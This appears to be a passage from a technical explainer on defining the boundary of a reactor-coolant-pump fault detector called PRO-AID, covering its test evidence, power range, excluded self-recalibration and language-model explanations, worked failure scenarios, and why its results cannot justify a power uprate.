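| Evidence | All of 29 simulated faults from different weeks found; 12 months of silent running with at most one false notice; daily averages within 0.2% on fault-free records; test records at least two years apart from the fitting records |

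The plant conditions cover a narrower range than the 40 to 100 percent power that Nguyen and colleagues used to fit their models. If flow is proportional to power, then below about 74 percent power a 2 percent error in pump A's flow sensor changes the pressure comparison by less than 0.5 percent, which is too little for the detector to recognise the pattern of a faulty flow sensor. At 90 percent power, the same error changes the comparison by nearly 0.8 percent, which leaves some margin for noise. A plant with a steeper pump curve could justify a wider range.

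The 29 simulated faults are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the detector finds at least 90 percent of such faults, the same standard as in the UK weld case. The two-year gap makes the test more demanding, because pumps and sensors age. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble used real data from 2014 and 2018 to test detectors for clogged pump screens at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey.

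The boundary also leaves out two of PRO-AID's features. The program can recalibrate itself during operation, which would conflict with the rule on fixed parameters and might cause it to treat slow wear as normal. Fitting the model only once still carries some of this risk, because the fit assumes a healthy system. Technicians would therefore have to check the pumps and sensors by other means before engineers fit the model.

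PRO-AID can also use a language model to explain its diagnoses. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, argue that operators need to understand why and how something is wrong to choose the best corrective action. The notice in this example shows the three comparisons instead, because an engineer can recalculate them by hand and a language model might add a plausible cause that the measurements don't support. The licensee could add written explanations after testing them separately.

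### A failed sensor

Suppose the plant is at full power and pump A's flow sensor starts to read high, with the error growing by 0.1 percentage points a day. After about a week the flow comparison is disturbed, but the pressure and power comparisons are still within 0.5 percent. In the table of patterns, this combination corresponds to a fault in the total-flow sensor, even though that sensor is healthy. Because the disturbance is below 1.5 percent, the detector lists all three flow sensors instead of naming one.

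Technicians can check the three sensors with a portable flow meter. If the error passes 1.5 percent before they find the fault, it disturbs all three comparisons. Only a fault in pump A's flow sensor fits that pattern, so the detector identifies that sensor as the faulty one.

PRO-AID would remove the failed sensor from its list and carry on with the remaining measurements. At this plant, the detector would then have to calculate pump A's flow from the other two flow sensors, with nothing to check the result against. If the total-flow sensor also developed an error, it would disturb both the pressure and power comparisons for pump A, just as a worn impeller would. Under the boundary, the detector therefore shows "cannot judge" until technicians repair the sensor.

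### An unfamiliar plant state

If pump B stops, the plant no longer meets the condition that both pumps are running, and the detector shows "cannot judge" once fewer than 12 hours of the day's data qualify. An unfamiliar state that satisfies every written condition is harder to handle.

Suppose staff restart the plant after refuelling and leave a bypass valve beside pump A partly open. About 3 percent of the water leaving pump A returns to its inlet instead of going to the steam generators. Power is steady, both pumps are running and every sensor reads correctly. Pump A's flow sensor is upstream of the bypass, so the two pumps' flow readings add up to more than the total flow, by about 3 percent of one pump's flow. The pressure and power comparisons are normal.

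The only listed fault that fits is an error in the total-flow sensor, so the detector wrongly reports that fault with high confidence. The flow comparison assumes that no water leaves between the sensors, and none of the monitors checks this. A technician tests the total-flow sensor and finds that it works correctly. This rules out that fault, so the detector switches to "cannot judge" and the engineers look for a cause that isn't on the list. Afterwards, they could add the valve's position to the inputs, which would count as a new version.

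The wrong notice wastes no more than a few hours of work because the detector can only notify people. If it were allowed to correct the total-flow reading automatically, the mistake would also affect the reactor power calculation, which uses that reading.

### A request to run closer to a limit

Under US rules, analyses of emergency cooling must assume that the reactor has been running at 102 percent of its licensed power. The extra 2 percent allows for errors in measuring power, and a licensee may use a smaller allowance if it can justify one. Suppose the detector has found no flow error for a year, and the licensee's engineers propose reducing the allowance to 0.4 percent and raising the reactor's power by 1.6 percent. This would give a 1,000-megawatt plant about 16 megawatts more to sell.

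The authority entry forbids this use of the results, and a simple calculation supports the ban. The detector would probably notice a 0.4 percent error in the total-flow sensor alone, because that equals 0.8 percent of one pump's flow. But if all three flow sensors read 0.9 percent low, perhaps because technicians calibrated them against the same faulty reference, their readings would still agree. The pressure and power comparisons would each be off by just under 0.5 percent, and the detector would report "no fault found". The reactor would be producing about 0.9 percent more power than the instruments showed, an error that the existing allowance covers but the proposed one does not.

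The licensee could follow RegLab's advice by basing the request on a more accurate, independently calibrated flow meter and using the detector only as a secondary check. It would still need a licence amendment to raise the power. The detector's new role would need its own boundary and a test with a 0.4 percent error in all three flow sensors at once, which the current version would fail.
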